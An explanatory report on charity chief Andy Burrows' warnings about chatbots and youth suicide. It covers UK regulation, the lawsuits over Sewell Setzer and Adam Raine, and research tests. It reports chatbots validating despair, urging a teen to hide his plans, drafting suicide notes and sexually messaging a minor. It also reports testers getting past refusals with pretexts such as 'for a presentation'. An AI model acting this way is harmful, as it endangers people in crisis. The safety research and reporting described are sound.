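# Andy Burrows' warnings that AI chatbots encourage self-harm and suicide among young people

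## Who is Andy Burrows, and what exactly are the warnings?

Andy Burrows is chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent suicide among young people. Since October 2024, Burrows has warned that technology companies release AI chatbots without basic protections, and that these chatbots can put young people at risk of self-harm and suicide. The warnings grew out of the charity's earlier campaign about social media, which began with the death of a teenager.

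Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, died in November 2017. An inquest in 2022 heard that in the six months before her death she had interacted with 16,300 pieces of content on Instagram, and that 2,100 of them, about one in eight, were about subjects such as self-harm, depression and suicide. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from "depression and the negative effects of online content".

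The Molly Rose Foundation began work in her memory in 2018. Burrows started advising it in October 2023 and later became its first chief executive, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Andy Burrows Appointed as First MRF CEO*. He had earlier been head of child safety and online policy at the NSPCC, a large British children's charity. His background is in public policy, regulated markets and consumer affairs, which shows in his tendency to discuss chatbots as products with safety defects. The charity asks anyone who is struggling to text MRF to 85258, which reaches a trained volunteer at Shout, the UK's crisis text line.

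A companion chatbot plays a character, friend or partner in continuing conversation. On Character.AI, a platform that dates from 2021, users invent the characters and the company's software writes the replies. The pretence can be thorough. When the Leicester law academic Andelka Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked two Character.AI characters in November 2026 whether they were human, both replied that they were. (The company's future is uncertain: Markus Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a bankruptcy filing and a $10 million offer for a package including the app and its users' chat histories.)

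People use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for tasks from homework to coding, and also for emotional support. They matter here because so many children use them. According to the BBC's *'A predator in your home'*, the advice and research group Internet Matters found that two-thirds of 9-to-17-year-olds had used AI chatbots, and that the most popular were ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI.

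The Online Safety Act, a 2023 UK law, requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it.

### The warnings in date order

In October 2024 the Telegraph reported that Character.AI hosted chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old whom two teenagers murdered in 2023. The BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* quotes Burrows calling their creation a "sickening action" that would cause "further heartache" to those who loved Molly, and saying that stronger regulation of AI and user-generated platforms "cannot come soon enough". Character.AI's terms already forbade impersonation, and the company said that users had made the bots and that it deleted them once it learned of them. Burrows' complaint was about moderation and the distress to bereaved people,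 not anything the two bots had written to a user. At the time, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, was already suing the company over his suicide.

Burrows' statement of 29 April 2025 was much broader. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. In LBC's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns* (2025), Burrows said that companies had "hurriedly rushed out" chatbots in "an all too familiar battle for market share", and that new evidence of missing safeguards was emerging every week. He called "poorly regulated chatbots" a "clear risk" to the safety of users and the wider public, with dangers ranging "from child sex abuse to inciting acts of violence and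 even suicide".

Burrows mentioned suicide last in that list, in a response to a story about sexual role-play, and he limited the charge to "poorly regulated" chatbots. Much of the statement was about Ofcom, whose response he called "muddled and confused" because the regulator had "repeatedly declined to state" whether chatbots could trigger the Act's duties on illegal content.

Burrows also criticised individual companies in 2025. After the charity asked Ofcom to investigate Meta's chatbots, he said in a Molly Rose Foundation statement that Meta was "still largely paying lip service to regulation". In October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s talking to its characters. The BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* reported his response that it had again taken "sustained pressure from the media and politicians" to make a technology firm act.

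By November 2025 Burrows was directing his criticism mainly at politicians. He told the BBC that the government and Ofcom had been too slow to clarify how far the Act covered chatbots, and that this had "allowed preventable harm to remain unchecked". He added that it was "so disheartening that politicians seem unable to learn the lessons" of a decade of social media.

Burrows' tone softened in February 2026, when Keir Starmer's government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. In the UK Government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"*, he welcomed the prospect of "action against high-risk AI Chatbots" and called the announcement a "downpayment". He wanted the government to follow it with a new Online Safety Act that made product safety "the cost of doing business in the UK".

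In mid-2026, with Andy Burnham about to replace Starmer, dozens of organisations asked for stronger accountability for harm from chatbots and social media. Burrows said the new prime minister would "inherit a patchwork of online safety measures", according to PoliticsHome's *Dozens of organisations urge Burnham to strengthen online safety laws*. The Molly Rose Foundation has since pressed the Burnham government on a related issue, the social media ban for under-16s that Starmer had announced. The charity's *Research & Evidence* page lists a joint warning that teenagers want more protection than such a ban can offer.

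In these statements Burrows names Character.AI and Meta but not ChatGPT. The charity he runs, the Molly Rose Foundation, does name ChatGPT in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its response to a government consultation. The response cites research in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got harmful material about self-harm out of ChatGPT, particularly in longer conversations. (The group was still reporting harmful replies to teenage test accounts in December 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).) The charity also objected to "sycophantic and affirming" replies, which flatter and agree with the user, because they "can reinforce rather than challenge suicidality". This is the fullest version of the case about suicide, more specific than any of Burrows' press quotations.

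### The claims inside the warnings

A press statement runs facts and opinions together. Four claims recur in these, and they need different kinds of support.

One authentic transcript is enough to prove that chatbots can produce content encouraging suicide. It is harder to establish how often this happens, and harder still to establish whether a reply changed what a person went on to do. Encouragement also differs from validation. A reply encourages self-harm or suicide if it urges or helps a person towards it. A reply validates if it affirms what the person feels or believes, which becomes dangerous when it affirms a wish to self-harm or die. A chatbot that changes the subject when somebody discloses suicidal ideation (thinking about, considering or planning suicide) has done neither, though it has failed to offer help. In April 2025 Burrows used the word "inciting", which is a form of encouragement.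 A year later the charity used "reinforce", which is closer to validation, a weaker charge that is probably easier to document.

The claim that firms release chatbots without adequate testing is part fact and part judgement. Which tests a company ran and which safeguards it had at release (refusals, crisis-line messages, age checks, parental controls) are matters of fact, though the evidence is mostly in internal company files. Whether they were adequate depends on a standard, and people can disagree about where to set it. Burrows' April 2025 statement was more about haste and missing protections than about testing. He came closest to criticising testing when he called it "shocking that Meta failed to identify the potential harm" in its risk assessment. His remark about market share is a claim about motive, and he offered no internal documents to support it. The companies also dispute the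 premise. In 2024 Character.AI said it already had protections aimed at suicidal and self-harming behaviour, the BBC reported. If so, the charity's 2026 statement that many chatbots "display a lack of any basic safeguarding measures" is too sweeping for that company at least, and the dispute is over whether its protections worked.

Burrows calls the harm preventable, and the charity called the risks at Meta "foreseeable" in its complaint to Ofcom. These are different claims. A risk is foreseeable if a competent firm should have known about it, and the argument for that is strong. The inquest into Molly's death reached its conclusion in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a company with teenage users had public notice that what a young person reads on a screen can contribute to self-harm. Harm is preventable if it would not have happened had the company acted differently.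 Meta tightened its chatbots' rules after press coverage, which showed that a remedy had been available but not that it would have averted a particular death, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Burrows' phrase in November 2025 was "preventable harm", which requires less proof than "preventable deaths", although the charity also uses the second phrase to describe its mission.

Burrows' charge that regulators have been "too slow" is a judgement about policy, but it rests on facts that Ofcom largely conceded. On the day of his April 2025 statement, an Ofcom director, Mark Bunting, told MPs that the legal position on some of the technology was "not entirely clear". Ten months later the Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, were still asking for dedicated guidance in their *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*. In May 2026 *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, from the law firm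 Stephenson Harwood, still put some chatbot output outside the Act. Lorna Woods, an internet law professor at the University of Essex whose work contributed to the Act's framework, saw the problem differently. She told the BBC that the law "is clear but doesn't match the market", because it misses some services where a user talks to a chatbot one-to-one. On her view, Ofcom could have explained the Act sooner, but only Parliament could extend it to those services.

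In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the American technology-policy think tank ITIF accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for effective regulation, but urges US legislators not to rush into it.

### Does the comparison with social media hold?

When Burrows speaks of "a decade of social media" and an "all too familiar" race, he is comparing how companies and governments have handled chatbots with how they handled social media. Companies launch a product, compete for users and add protections after a scandal, and governments pass laws years later. The comparison is historically fair. Molly died in 2017, the Online Safety Act passed in 2023, and its codes for protecting children took effect only in July 2025. Character.AI and Meta both tightened their rules for teenagers after public criticism, much as Burrows describes.

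NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool* argues that friendliness in a chatbot drives engagement and revenue, just as it does on social media. The Molly Rose Foundation points to experiments with 3,300 American adults in which companion chatbots answered a goodbye with a manipulative appeal to stay, which increased further engagement by up to fourteen times. These experiments measured how long adults kept using the chatbots, not whether they harmed themselves.

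The comparison is weaker when it comes to how harm might occur. A feed ranks posts that other people have written and shows a user more of whatever holds their attention. The danger comes largely from the accumulation of harmful posts. In a 2025 test by the charity, researchers ran an account posing as a 15-year-old girl and engaged briefly with material about suicide, self-harm and depression. Afterwards, 96% of the videos that TikTok's main feed recommended were potentially harmful. Those videos had an average of more than 303,000 likes each, so many people could have reported them.

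A chatbot writes each reply for one person, in response to what that person has just typed. Strangers don't see the reply, and parents may find it only much later, if at all. It can also affirm a person's despair in their own terms, which a recommended video cannot do. But users often tell a chatbot about their distress in plain words, so it can respond at once with a crisis line or a suggestion to talk to someone, whereas a feed has to infer distress from viewing habits. Whether a chatbot is better or worse than a feed for a person in crisis may therefore depend on how well it is designed.

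So the findings about Instagram in Molly's case are not evidence about ChatGPT or Character.AI. Even for social media, the evidence is less settled than the word "lessons" suggests. The charity acknowledges that a 2026 government review found a small correlation between time on social media and poor mental health, but could not determine whether one caused the other across the population. The charity argues that the evidence of harm to individual children is strong, and that uncertainty about design features is no reason to wait.

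The difference between chatbots and social media strengthens Burrows' argument about responsibility. Social media companies have long defended themselves as conduits for what other people post. NYU Stern observes that a company that shapes its chatbot's voice has a much weaker claim to that defence. The imitation bots of October 2024 fall somewhere between the two, because a user chose to imitate Molly but Character.AI's software produced the conversation.

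Remedies for social media do not transfer neatly to chatbots either. ITIF calls the two kinds of platform "vastly different" and opposes copying age verification and loose definitions of harm from social media bills into chatbot bills. Burrows' charity, the Molly Rose Foundation, would reject much of that argument, but it does not want simply to extend a social media ban. Its *Calls for social media bans* (2026) objected that such bans could draw attention away from "the mental health risks of chatbots", which Australia's ban left out. The University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children* (2026) likewise argues that better design is likely to do more than age limits alone. The design changes differ, though. For social media, the charity proposes a conditional ban on personalised recommendations to under-16s. A chatbot may have no feed to switch off, so its maker has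 to change the replies themselves.

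## What happened in the cases behind the warnings?

Two of the best-documented cases involved companion chatbots on Character.AI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. A 13-year-old British boy, whose family has kept him anonymous, survived. Two others involved ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. Viktoria, a 20-year-old Ukrainian living in Poland, survived and is receiving medical help.

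Burrows did not present any of these cases as evidence for his warnings, though the press reported some of them alongside the warnings and they are useful for testing what he said. The BBC quoted him in an article that covered Sewell and the British boy, but he named neither, and his comments there were about how slow the government and Ofcom had been. For its report on Viktoria, the BBC sought comment from a different online safety adviser, John Carr. Adam's story became public through his parents' lawsuit.

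Anyone affected by these accounts can call Samaritans free, at any hour, on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

### Sewell Setzer and Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023 and used it for about ten months. At the time, app stores rated it suitable for children aged 12 and over. The fullest account of his use is in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway decided how much of a lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia, could go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order sets out Garcia's version of events, and Conway made no findings about what happened.

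On that account, Sewell talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also to one presented as a licensed therapist. The published messages are romantic and in places sexual. One character asked him not to entertain the "romantic or sexual interests of other women". He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. He withdrew to his bedroom and left the basketball team, and his schoolwork suffered. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

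In their last exchange, Sewell wrote of coming "home" to the character, and the character asked him to come. Garcia told the BBC that the messages encouraged suicidal thoughts. The last exchange is ambiguous on its own, because it does not mention death and software continuing a love story will tend to answer such a line with a welcome. But a person who knew how unhappy Sewell was might have asked what he meant. Conway also refers to remarks the characters made about suicide, without quoting them.

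In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had employed both men before and later rehired them. She claimed wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, among other things. Character.AI denied the allegations.

The company's main defence was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covers its users' right to receive what the characters write. It cited earlier lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. It also argued that product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods, does not apply to Character.AI because it is a service.

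Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the output of the chatbot's large language model (LLM) as speech. The defendants had compared the output with video games and social media, which US courts protect. In her view, they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Courts protect speech because it expresses something, and she doubted that a person had chosen to express anything in a reply that a model generated.

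On product liability, Conway separated the app's design from its content. Garcia complained about what the characters wrote, but also that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from such defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction matters beyond Florida because it lets a family sue over how a company built a chatbot without asking a court to punish particular words. It may be hard to maintain in practice, because a chatbot's design directly affects what it writes.

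She also found it plausible that the defendants owed users a duty of care, because by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk they could control. Burrows' charity makes a similar argument about foreseeable harm, though Conway was ruling on untested allegations. She let the claims against Google proceed and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

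Character Technologies immediately asked for permission to appeal. The free-speech group FIRE supported the request, and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's treatment of the constitutional question "cursory". No higher court resolved that question in this case. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before the court had reached the merits. So no court has decided whether Character.AI was defective or whether it contributed to Sewell's death. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is up for sale under court supervision, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

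### The British 13-year-old

The British boy used Character.AI from October 2023 to June 2024, so his use overlapped with Sewell's. He is autistic, other pupils were bullying him, and he went to the app for friendship. The messages his family showed the BBC changed in nature over those months.

The chatbot's early messages were sympathetic about the bullying. Later it told the boy it loved him and criticised his parents, who by then had taken him out of school, for restricting him. It wrote that they "aren't taking you seriously as a human being". It then sent sexually explicit messages and encouraged him to run away. Near the end it wrote about being together after death, which the BBC said seemed to suggest suicide.

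His mother calls this grooming. The sequence resembles what human groomers do, moving from sympathy to declarations of love and then to sex and separation from the family. Groomers do this deliberately, though, and the messages can't show that anyone at Character.AI intended it. Even without intent, it is serious that the software sent a 13-year-old sexual messages and messages urging him to leave home.

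Character.AI told the BBC it could not comment on the case. The BBC reported no lawsuit, and the public has only the extracts the family chose to share. This is the only British case of the four, which makes it the most relevant to the law Burrows wants to change, but no court has examined it.

### Adam Raine and Raine v. OpenAI

Adam used ChatGPT regularly from September 2024 until his death on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he first used it to study geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, ask about universities, and prepare for his driving test. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness, anxiety and feeling nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog.

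ChatGPT's first replies to this were not obviously bad. It explained emotional numbness and asked whether Adam wanted to say more, though his family objects that it did not point him to a professional. The later messages are much more damaging to OpenAI. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, it asked him not to. He worried that his parents would blame themselves, and ChatGPT treated this as no reason to stay alive. His parents also allege that it gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

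If the quotations are accurate and in context, the chatbot went beyond validation to encouragement, in any ordinary sense of the word, because it asked a suicidal boy to hide the evidence from people who could help him.

ChatGPT did show Adam crisis-line messages. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT showed "cursory hotline resources" and then carried on helping and engaging. OpenAI cites the same messages in its defence, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The two sides seem to agree that the referrals happened, but they disagree about whether a referral means much when the conversation continues as before.

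The family traces this to OpenAI's instructions to the model. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI replaced this refusal in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The new instructions were to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. They say OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

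A company could have had a decent reason for the first change, because a flat refusal can leave a desperate person feeling rejected. The Raines have to show that OpenAI told its model to stay in the conversation without making sure that it could do so safely. Matthew Raine also told senators that, according to press reports, OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to beat Google. Burrows complains of this kind of haste, though he was speaking of the industry in general.

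The family is suing for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and for unfair business practices and wrongful death. They have also brought a survival action, which lets relatives pursue claims that the dead person could have brought. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". In its filing, the company says Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts and other significant risk factors from several years before he used ChatGPT (Stocktwits, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). It also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT, citing terms that require teenagers to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass protective measures or use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (Lawler, *OpenAI denies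 liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*). OpenAI also invokes Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement that Carrier Management (2025) printed, he said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

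Edelson has the stronger argument about misuse. Misuse generally helps a manufacturer's defense only when the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that writes instructions for conversations about suicide has plainly foreseen that users will start them. A rule in the terms of use is also weak protection, because a person in crisis is the least likely to follow it. Section 230 also seems to fit poorly, because ChatGPT wrote its own replies. The argument about causation is much more substantial and may decide the case.

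As of December 2026, Adam's case appears still to be in its pretrial stage, with no ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective or played a part in his death. In February a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Adam's case is one of them. By August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

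### The later suits against OpenAI

Many of the later suits are about adults. Suits over deaths in 2025 concern men of 23, 26, 40 and 48 and a boy of 17. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that in June 2026 a mother sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT the night she died. The adult cases are relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe for people in distress, but they provide little evidence on whether children need separate rules.

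One of the newest cases does concern a child, Mathias Habib, who died at 15. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law filed a suit over his death in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that same week, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. This may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state can try to show that OpenAI misled parents without proving what caused any one suicide.

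### Viktoria

Viktoria left Ukraine with her mother at 17, after the Russian invasion of 2022. In the BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*, she describes missing her friends and confiding in ChatGPT, in Russian, for up to six hours a day in the summer of 2025. She liked its informality. Her mental health worsened, she spent time in hospital and lost her job, and the hospital discharged her without access to a psychiatrist. In July, about six months after she first shared her worries with ChatGPT, she began discussing suicide with it.

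The BBC obtained transcripts in which ChatGPT evaluated the plan she described, drafted a suicide note and belittled the effect her death would have on others. It attributed her suicidal thoughts to a "brain malfunction", though it could not diagnose one. It also pressed her to keep talking: "Write to me. I am with you." At moments it seemed to correct itself and wrote that it must not describe methods. But it did not give her emergency contacts, recommend professional help or suggest that she speak to her mother.

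Dennis Ougrin, a professor of child psychiatry at Queen Mary University of London, read the transcripts for the BBC. He thought such messages could be especially toxic because they seemed to come from "an authentic friend almost", and that they pushed aside the family support that helps protect young people.

Viktoria did not act on the replies. She says they immediately made her feel worse and more likely to take her own life. Showing them to her mother, Svitlana, helped, and Viktoria then agreed to see a psychiatrist. Her health has improved, and she is grateful to her Polish friends for their support.

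OpenAI's support team told Svitlana that the chatbot's replies were "absolutely unacceptable" and broke the company's safety standards, and promised an urgent review. Four months after the complaint, the family had heard no findings. The company told the BBC that Viktoria had been using an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. The BBC reported no lawsuit, but this case has the clearest evidence of the four about what a chatbot wrote, because journalists had the transcripts and OpenAI accepted that the messages were unacceptable.

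### Romance, homework and secrecy

Character.AI's product was the relationship between user and character. Sewell and the British boy went there to talk to characters, and their conversations became love stories in which references to death or reunion could pass as part of the plot. A safeguard that looks for plain statements of suicidal intent might well miss such references. Adam and Viktoria wrote to ChatGPT directly about suicide, so its replies are harder to excuse as misunderstanding, and the case for calling them encouragement is stronger.

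Adam's case is perhaps the more worrying for parents, because nothing about it looked risky at the start. His parents believed ChatGPT was a study tool. After his death, they searched his phone for signs of bullying or trouble on social media before they found the chats. Forbidding companion apps would not have prevented this.

In all four cases, the family didn't know what was happening. The British boy's mother checked his computer several times and saw nothing wrong. He had installed a VPN, software that disguises an internet connection, to use Character.AI, and his older brother found the messages. Secrecy alone doesn't count against a chatbot, since teenagers have always kept secrets from their parents, but in three of the cases the chatbot's own messages disparaged the family or helped keep it from finding out. Sewell's published messages contain nothing comparable.

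The crisis-line messages differ too. Adam received them and the conversation went on, while Viktoria got none. A rule that a chatbot must display a helpline would have changed Viktoria's conversations but might have made no difference to Adam's. (Why safeguards weaken over long conversations is a separate technical question.)

### What a transcript can and cannot prove

A complete and authentic transcript is very good evidence of what a chatbot said. It shows who raised suicide first, how the chatbot replied, whether a crisis line appeared and how the conversation continued. Few other influences on a young person leave such a record.

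Chat extracts are weaker evidence. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, OpenAI says the Raines' original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and the company has given the court the full transcripts under seal. The public therefore can't check either side's selection. Context could soften some of the messages to Adam, but it is hard to imagine any that would justify asking him to conceal his plans.

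Totals can also mislead. Matthew Raine told senators that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but a reply urging Adam to call a suicide helpline would presumably add to that count just as a harmful one would. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals leaves out everything ChatGPT wrote between them. The rise in Adam's use after February 2025 doesn't show that the new instructions caused it, since he may have written more because he was feeling worse.

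The same difficulty affects any claim about the cause of a death. A transcript records one relationship in a life that also includes family, school, illness and loss, so it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Garcia is certain that Sewell would be alive if he had never downloaded the app, and Matthew Raine is equally sure about ChatGPT's part in Adam's death. They knew their sons, and their views deserve weight, but they can't observe how their sons' lives would otherwise have gone. Viktoria can at least describe how the messages made her feel, but that doesn't establish what she would have done without them.

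OpenAI points out that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. That history shows that the product did not create those thoughts, but its replies could still have harmed him, and bad replies may do the most harm to people already at risk. American civil courts do not usually require a defendant's conduct to be the only cause of an injury. A jury could therefore accept everything OpenAI says about Adam's earlier difficulties and still find that ChatGPT contributed substantially to his death, or it could find the evidence insufficient.

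## Does the evidence show that chatbots encourage self-harm and suicide?

Chatbots have repeatedly encouraged self-harm and suicide in researchers' tests, and companion apps still did so often in 2026. Nobody has measured whether such replies have led more young people to harm themselves. In most of the research, testers pretend to be in distress and grade the replies, so the results depend heavily on what they ask and what they count as a failure.

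### Why a chatbot agrees with a person in despair

Companies train chatbots partly by asking people to compare replies and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. People tend to like agreement, so the model learns the sycophancy that Burrows' charity objects to. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a comparison in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

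A bias toward warm, validating replies matters little when someone wants encouragement to go for a run, but a lot when someone writes that nobody would miss them. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describe a study in which chatbots graded possible replies to a suicidal patient. The chatbots overrated warm and validating replies, even when suicide experts thought them clinically inappropriate.

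Companion chatbots also contribute to the problem because they are designed to keep a fiction going, such as a love story, and a character who stops to give a helpline number interrupts it. In another study that Zuromski and colleagues review, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to join her "AI friends" in eternity. Three in ten of the chatbots supported the wish, apparently because they treated a euphemism for suicide as part of the fiction.

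A chatbot that remembers past chats can deepen a user's attachment to it. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) warns that such a chatbot can seem like a therapist who knows the user, though it can't reliably identify alarming details. Memory could also help if the software used it to connect warning signs from different days.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that offers a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI didn't explain the cause in detail. One likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so hundreds of intimate messages can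 outweigh a general instruction to be careful.

### What the 2025 tests counted as failure

The best-known test is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). The campaign group's researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about drink and drugs. They asked 20 prepared questions from each account. Within 65 minutes, ChatGPT had written the depressed girl a suicide plan. When it refused a question, the researchers could often get an answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend.

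The headline figure of 53% came from a second stage, in which the researchers sent the same 60 questions, 20 times each, to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful, meaning that a reply could result in injury or unsafe behaviour.

That 53% covers all three subjects, and the share for the self-harm questions alone was 44%, according to Zuromski and colleagues. Many of the questions were direct requests for dangerous material, so neither figure shows how often a distressed teenager would receive it in an ordinary chat. ChatGPT also frequently offered crisis hotlines, PBS reported. Still, helping a child plan self-harm is encouragement, no matter who raised the subject, and a safeguard is poor if a one-line excuse can get around it.

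The group then compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. Futurism reported that the group judged 63 of 120 GPT-5 replies harmful, or 53%. Kaun (2026), presenting the group's research, gives 43% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had scored 53% in the first test, so the 10-point gap that the group took as evidence that GPT-5 was worse is no bigger than the gap between GPT-4o's own two scores.

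In a study by RAND, an American research organisation, thirteen mental health clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how risky it would be to answer them. The questions ranged from requests for statistics to requests for dangerous information. Ryan McBain and colleagues then put the questions repeatedly to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and published the results in *Psychiatric Services* in 2025. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* puts the number of replies at 9,000.

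None of the three chatbots directly answered a question in the riskiest category, HealthDay reported, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels below it. RAND measured how directly the chatbots answered, which isn't the same as measuring harm. Direct answers to questions about national statistics are useful, as is direct advice to someone who asks for help with suicidal thoughts. The worrying results are direct answers to questions that clinicians considered dangerous.

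Common Sense Media, an American child advocacy group, and psychiatrists from Stanford tested whether ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI recognised danger and took reasonable steps to prevent harm. All four had improved at handling plain statements of suicidal intent, but did much worse when testers revealed symptoms gradually. Meta AI stopped raising concerns about one tester's eating disorder when the tester blamed an upset stomach, and it cheerfully supported another's plan to leave school. The assessment consists of expert judgements and transcripts, with no overall failure rate.

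Meta's own test in June 2025 recorded a 54.8% failure rate on suicide and self-harm. The figure emerged in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company, and Meta said it had not launched the product it tested. Without the prompts and the marking scheme, outsiders can't tell whether a failure meant that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or that it left out a helpline number.

### Have newer models improved?

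OpenAI says that its models have encouraged self-harm and suicide. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI claims a further 50% improvement in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but doesn't give the starting score.

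Outside tests show less steady progress. For *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) reran the *Fake Friend* questions on newer models. They rated 12% of GPT-5's replies on self-harm and suicide harmful, 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, whose mental health chatbot, Ash, had 0.4% of its replies rated harmful. They had an interest in making general-purpose chatbots look bad, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5. Every model tested scored almost perfectly on two other sets of questions, including one designed to trick it into giving dangerous information.

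RAND repeated its 30 questions in March 2026 on five newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the models gave direct answers to 4.6% of the riskiest questions when used on the companies' own websites, compared with 24.8% when used through the API. An outside firm that builds a game or a homework app on one of these models may therefore get a less guarded chatbot than the one on the company's site.

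By September 2026, chatbots nearly always responded to a plain disclosure by recommending outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The chatbots recommended help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply. The simulated user then refused, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

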